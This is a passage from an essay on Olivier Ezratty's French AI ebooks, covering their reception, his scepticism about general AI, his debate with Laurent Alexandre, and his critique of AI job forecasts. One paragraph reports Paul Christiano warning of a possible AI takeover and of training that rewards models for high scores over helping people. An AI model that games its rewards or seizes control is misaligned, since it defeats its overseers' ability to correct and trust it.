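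Ezratty's list of main changes does not include large language models, even though OpenAI had presented GPT-3, which could write fluent text on almost any subject, nine months earlier. He may well have covered them in the pages on language processing, but he evidently did not consider them one of the year's main developments. GPT-3 had already exceeded a limit he gave in his article on fake AI, fourteen months before the model came out. He wrote that hardware could only handle networks with a few billion parameters (mostly weights), and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

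The 2021 edition is the latest, and Ezratty's list of publications, *Books and papers*, last revised in April 2026, includes no newer one. That edition came out 21 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a company that downloads the book today gets a guide to the AI market as it was before chatbots dominated it.

By 2021 Ezratty was also updating another very long book, a free French ebook on quantum computing that he had begun in 2018 and revised every September. He switched to English seven months after the last AI edition with *Understanding Quantum Technologies* (2021), which had 836 pages and promised the same "360 degrees" overview as the AI ebook. The next editions grew even faster than the AI ones had, reaching 1,554 pages in 2024. In *Understanding Quantum Technologies 2025* (2025), he said he had reduced the length for the first time, by 30 pages. According to Ezratty's general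 page for *Understanding Quantum Technologies*, the PDF is still free, and readers can also buy a paperback on Amazon.

Ezratty did not give a reason for ending the AI series in any of these places, but the most likely reason is lack of time. In September 2019 he had to publish the quantum book while still revising the AI ebook. The next autumn he published only the quantum book, and the AI edition came out in February. His other regular publications stopped at about the same time. He lists the April 2019 startup guide and the January 2020 CES report as the last in their series.

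He has since returned to AI mainly in his work on quantum technology. In January 2024 he published a 24-page paper, with a 70-page appendix, on how chatbots could help people who teach, study or research quantum science. He then spent a year coordinating a paper on quantum computing and AI for the European Union's quantum research programme. That 32-page paper, which has 38 authors, came out in May 2025.

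## Reception in France and the argument over general AI and jobs

Ezratty counted more than 32,000 downloads of the 2017 edition in its first thirteen months, which he took as a sign that readers wanted practical information on AI without the usual alarm. That is a lot for a 362-page business text in French, but some people never open what they download, and others may share one copy with a whole department. He gave no download figures when he announced the next two editions, so it is unclear whether the audience grew along with the book.

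Press coverage was much more limited. Ezratty keeps a list of his media appearances on his blog, *Revue de presse et événements*, which he calls incomplete. It includes only one article about the ebook's contents, an October 2017 piece on the website We Are The Talent that discussed the pages on human resources. The same month, Guillaume Serries cited Ezratty in a ZDNet article on what AI could do for a company. FrenchWeb, a news site about the technology industry, interviewed him in January 2018 about the spread of AI tools in companies, and the business daily *Les Echos* interviewed him in March about the data that AI systems need. Ezratty does not mention the ebook in his entry for either interview.

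Journalists wrote about his other publications. ZDNet covered his 2019 CES report, and *Les Echos* covered that year's startup guide. The list has nothing comparable for the 2018, 2019 or 2021 editions of the AI ebook, perhaps because a trade show is more newsworthy than a reference book. Critical reviews are hard to find, and the public record is mostly mentions and interviews. There is little sign that anyone checked the technical content apart from the few proofreaders and the readers who reported mistakes.

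The ebooks probably did more for Ezratty's reputation. In May 2016, the channel TV5 Monde introduced him as an AI specialist, "ce que je ne suis pas vraiment" (which I'm not really), he noted in his list, adding that the label sticks quickly once you have published nine articles and an ebook. In November 2018 he spoke at a congress on AI held by the CGT, one of France's largest trade unions, and *Libération* cited him in its report. The following summer the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an assembly that advises the French government and parliament, heard him as it prepared its own work on AI. CESE's *Questions à Olivier Ezratty* (2019) introduces him as a consultant, a trainer at Capgemini Institut and a member of the telecoms regulator's scientific council, but does not mention the ebook.

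Many of these audiences wanted to know about jobs. When Ezratty gave talks and a training course in Brest in March 2020, *Le Télégramme* asked in the headline of its interview whether companies would use AI to replace people.

### Too many fears, too little imagination

Ezratty dealt with fears of AI in a single parenthesis when he announced the 2018 edition. He thought there were too many fears and too few positive fantasies, and that both lacked imagination. He added that human civilisation faced far greater threats before any general AI could appear.

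The complaint about imagination is fair as a comment on the public debate, but an unimaginative fear can still be justified. The claim about greater threats depends mainly on when general AI arrives. A war or a climate disaster could easily come first if general AI is a century away, but the order is much less obvious if it is ten years away. Ezratty did not name the greater threats in the announcement or compare their likelihood with that of an AI disaster. Even if other threats are greater, governments can prepare for both those and AI.

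Ezratty called AI "une boîte à outils" (a toolbox) and told people to stop agonising over whether a product was really AI. He was talking about definitions, but the comparison also makes AI sound less frightening, because a toolbox has no goals of its own. That was reasonable for the systems of 2017, such as image recognisers that only labelled images. The comparison is less reassuring once developers combine the tools into a program that carries out long tasks by itself, because the program can do harm that none of its parts could do alone.

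Ezratty was more concerned about bias, which he traced to data, algorithms, people and too much reliance on the past. Such bias matters a great deal in systems like the Durham software he had looked into in 2017, which estimated whether suspects would reoffend. If the police patrol one district twice as often as another with the same amount of crime, they will record more offences there. Software trained on those records will then rate people from that district as more dangerous, and if officers trust it, they will patrol there even more. This can happen without any advance in AI, and his concern about bias is the part of Ezratty's position that needs the least revision today.

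### Laurent Alexandre and the hundredfold claim

Ezratty's most prominent French opponent was Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon and entrepreneur who had sold the health website Doctissimo almost ten years earlier. According to L'Obs' *10 choses à savoir sur Laurent Alexandre, gourou de l'intelligence artificielle* (2017), a video of his talk on AI at the French Senate had 1.25 million views on Facebook. He said computing, medicine and nanotechnology would soon give people superhuman abilities.

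In 2017, Alexandre told the summer conference of MEDEF, France's main employers' federation, that the productivity of AI grew a hundredfold every year. In the article on twelve myths, published on Opinions Libres, Ezratty asked what unit Alexandre was using and compared Nvidia's 2016 and 2017 graphics chips. Raw performance on deep learning calculations had improved by a factor of 1.8 to 9.3, depending on the calculation. In practice, the new chip trained a standard image-recognition network 2.4 times as fast as the old one and ran the trained network 3.7 times as fast.

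At 2.4 times a year, a hundredfold gain takes just over five years. At Alexandre's rate of a hundredfold a year, the gain after five years would be ten billionfold. Ezratty was clearly right that this rate was absurd for hardware, but a company can also buy more chips. He pointed out that forty of the new chips, working in parallel, would train a network about a hundred times as fast as one old chip. Better algorithms add further gains. AI could therefore improve much faster than the chips did, even if nothing grows a hundredfold every year for long.

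The two men debated on 11 December 2017 at Bobino, a Paris music hall, during an event called Startup Contest. Gaétan Raoul, reporting for the website Objets Connectés, called it a "combat de l'IA". The debaters were not at opposite extremes. That winter, Ezratty reviewed technology forecasts for 2017 and concluded that only those about the growing impact of AI had more or less held up.

Alexandre has since become more confident. At a dinner debate in January 2025, he said that human intelligence would be a thousandth of advanced AI's within a decade, according to the podcast episode *Laurent Alexandre and the Exponential Rise of Artificial Intelligence*. The episode's description also mentions a gain of one IQ point every 4.5 days, or about 81 a year. Ezratty's question about units applies here too. An IQ score shows how a person ranks among other people, so it cannot show that one mind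 is a thousand times as intelligent as another. Despite his bad numbers, Alexandre could still be right to expect AI to overtake people soon, and his view of the speed of change now looks more accurate than it did in 2017.

### From narrow AI to general AI

Many forecasters in 2017 expected narrow AI to lead to general AI and then, almost immediately, to an uncontrollable superintelligence. On Opinions Libres, Ezratty called this a dogma and said it wrongly assumed that intelligence is a matter of raw computing power. If that were true, Moore's law alone would eventually produce a machine equal to the brain.

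Ezratty thought the comparison made little sense. The brain does little calculation in the computer's sense, but it has a vast number of connections working in parallel. Scientists could not yet describe precisely how memory works, and neurons might be far more complex than scientists had believed ten or fifteen years earlier. Human intelligence also depends on experience and the senses, which he considered harder to imitate than some intellectual abilities. He complained that forecasters always talked about the cortex and forgot the cerebellum, which has four times as many neurons and controls learned movements such as walking and cycling. The brain also uses only 20 watts, far less than the AI systems of the time.

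These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will copy a brain soon. They count against general AI only if it has to be built by copying the brain, which Ezratty did not argue. He wrote that machines already far surpassed humans in many areas, which they had done without working like humans. The energy argument is more about the cost of general AI than about whether it is possible.

Ezratty accurately described the systems of 2017. Each did a narrow job, needed people to intervene at almost every stage, and could not reason by analogy, although he noted that researchers were working on this. His description was much less useful as a guide to the following decade. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI had released that month. The proof implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly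 improving on the standard approximate solutions is extremely hard for any computer. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

The model did this without an imitation cerebellum. The result shows that AI can produce original work of very high quality while most of Ezratty's questions about the brain remain open. It does not show that AI can do everything people do, because mathematics is a favourable subject for AI, since a computer can check each step of a proof. Ezratty listed no change in his view of general AI when he announced the 2019 edition, or in 2021.

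Ezratty also objected to the forecasters themselves. He admitted on Opinions Libres that most of them, "moi compris" (me included), had never programmed any AI. He had come across a talk in which a retired telecoms engineer showed the logo of TensorFlow, Google's AI programming tool, and said he had no idea what it did. Ezratty also criticized Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the singularity. People introduced Kurzweil as the head of all research at Google, but he led a team of about twenty. Ezratty thought Kurzweil simply surveyed current research and extrapolated from it, which worked for the near future but failed when the research stalled, as it had in nanotechnology. He recommended listening to researchers such as Yann LeCun and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia instead.

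That is sensible advice, but it doesn't settle how risky AI is, because specialists disagree. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, was already warning about advanced AI in 2014. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people. LeCun spent years dismissing such fears. A specialist's warning can still be wrong, but it isn't the kind of press review with slides that Ezratty was complaining about.

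### The technology giants and their good intentions

Ezratty was equally sceptical about the fear that the GAFAMI would take over every industry. On Opinions Libres he argued that they were among the most profitable companies in the world and that making drugs or cars would lower their margins, so they would rather sell technology to those industries. He gave the example of Google, which had bought eight robotics startups in quick succession. Commentators had decided that it would dominate the field, but three years later it was selling two of the startups, including Boston Dynamics, to the Japanese group SoftBank.

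Ezratty returned to the subject in 2019, arguing that the internet giants know a great deal about consumers but lack the business data that companies keep to themselves, and could get it only if those companies agreed. He thought newer firms that targeted one particular trade were a bigger threat to established businesses. This was useful advice for the ebook's readers, but it left out the power the giants already had as suppliers. Ezratty encouraged companies to use AI through the cloud, much of which belongs to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so these suppliers could have power over their customers without entering their industries.

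Ezratty also distrusted the large technology companies' promises of responsible AI. In 2016, Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM founded the Partnership on AI to discuss risks and good practice, and Apple joined in January 2017. Ezratty thought they were using the methods of a lobby by choosing the themes, inviting experts, organising debates and staying close to politicians. He believed they wanted to persuade governments that the industry could regulate itself, and to have suitable proposals ready if governments regulated it anyway. He thought the companies feared governments more than their own AI. This account of their motives is plausible, but it is not evidence of whether the risks they discussed were real.

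In the same article, he wrongly described OpenAI as an organisation that Elon Musk had set up to monitor and analyse the development of AI. OpenAI was building AI itself, and seven weeks before the article came out, one of its programs had beaten a professional player at the video game *Dota 2*.

The last of the twelve myths was that people would soon connect their brains to AI. Ezratty expected Musk's company Neuralink to end up treating diseases with its electrodes, despite its founder's promises about the future of education. This was a good guess, since Neuralink's first human patient, in 2024, was a paralysed man who used the implant to move a computer cursor.

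### The job forecasts

Ezratty had already reviewed job forecasts in the forerunner, but his fullest treatment of the subject came two years later. Ezratty (2018), in *Les fumeuses prévisions sur le futur de l’emploi et l’IA* ("Woolly forecasts about the future of jobs and AI"), went through 21 studies and forecasts published since 2013. They came from universities, international bodies such as the OECD, and firms such as Forrester, PwC and Gartner. These five, as he summarised them, give an idea of the range:

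| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne (Oxford) | September 2013 | 47% of US jobs disappear | 2023 |
| OECD | May 2016 | 9% of jobs in member countries can be automated | no date |
| Forrester | June 2016 | net loss of 7% of US jobs | 2025 |
| PwC | March 2017 | 38% of US jobs automated | 2030 |
| Gartner | December 2017 | net gain of 500,000 US jobs | 2020 |

The first line is unfair to Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. They estimated that 47% of American jobs were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two, but did not predict how many would disappear. Many journalists made the same mistake. Ezratty allowed that the study might prove right over 25 or 30 years.

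The OECD's figure was much lower mainly because the OECD assessed tasks instead of whole occupations. For example, a clerk might spend 60% of the day entering invoices and 40% calling customers about late payments. If software can enter the invoices, a study of occupations may count the whole job as lost, while a study of tasks would count the calls as remaining work. Ezratty and many later researchers preferred the second method, but it can understate job losses. If ten such clerks work in one office, the remaining calls are enough work for only four. In the myths article, Ezratty also claimed, without giving an example, that people working with AI do better than AI alone. Even where that is true, the employer may need fewer people.

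Ezratty's main argument was that a job can disappear within five years only if the technology to replace it already exists, because companies need time to find the money, persuade everyone involved and install it. Many technologies take ten to fifteen years to spread around the world, especially if they need new infrastructure. PwC had assumed that self-driving vehicles would be widespread from 2020, so its model projected the loss of many truck drivers' jobs. The argument works well for trucks, but less well for software that anyone with a web browser can start using the same day.

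He also found that forecasters contradicted themselves. Three months after forecasting a 7% net job loss by 2025, Forrester announced a 6% loss by 2021. That left only one percentage point for the last four years, when he would have expected losses to accelerate. In April 2017 Forrester forecast 7% again, but by 2027. Gartner based a later forecast on surveys of its clients, and Ezratty doubted that many executives would admit to planning staff cuts with AI. His own figures were not always reliable either. He reported that the World Economic Forum expected AI to create 122 million jobs and destroy 75 million, a net gain of 58 million, but the first number should be 133 million.

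In the article, Ezratty traces a claim that 85% of the jobs of 2030 did not exist yet. He saw it in a tweet from Kokoroe, a French training startup, which cited an article in *Le Figaro*. The newspaper had taken the figure from a report that the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank, had written for the computer maker Dell. The report had no proper source for the figure and referred to a Forbes article about freelancers, which mostly introduced a startup that finds them work.

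Even when jobs disappear, AI may not be the cause. Ezratty had pointed out on Opinions Libres that self-service tills transfer work to the customer without AI. In his 2018 survey, he blamed online shopping and handheld scanners for much of the expected decline in shop jobs. He also cited a study by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who calculated that each additional industrial robot in the United States between 1990 and 2007 had eliminated 6.2 jobs. Their estimate is better evidence than any of the forecasts because it is based on what had already happened, but it is about factory robots.

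France Stratégie, the French government's strategy unit, was also cautious. *Intelligence artificielle et travail* (2018) concluded that projections of AI's effect on jobs would remain uncertain for a long time, because an organisation's decision to adopt AI depends on cost, profitability, staff, customers and the wider context. That uncertainty is no reason to prefer the low estimates. Ezratty mostly accepted the report's conclusion and wrote that we know very little about the future of jobs. His one practical conclusion was that schools and training courses should prepare people for work that is not too repetitive and requires creativity and adaptability.

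By November 2026, the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*. That is about 1% of all American jobs, far below the losses in the gloomier forecasts. The report names AI only as a possible cause, and the size of the gap depends on how far the old trend would have continued anyway. It attributes the gap to reduced hiring, not layoffs. Surveys that ask executives how many staff they plan to replace would easily miss this slowdown in hiring.
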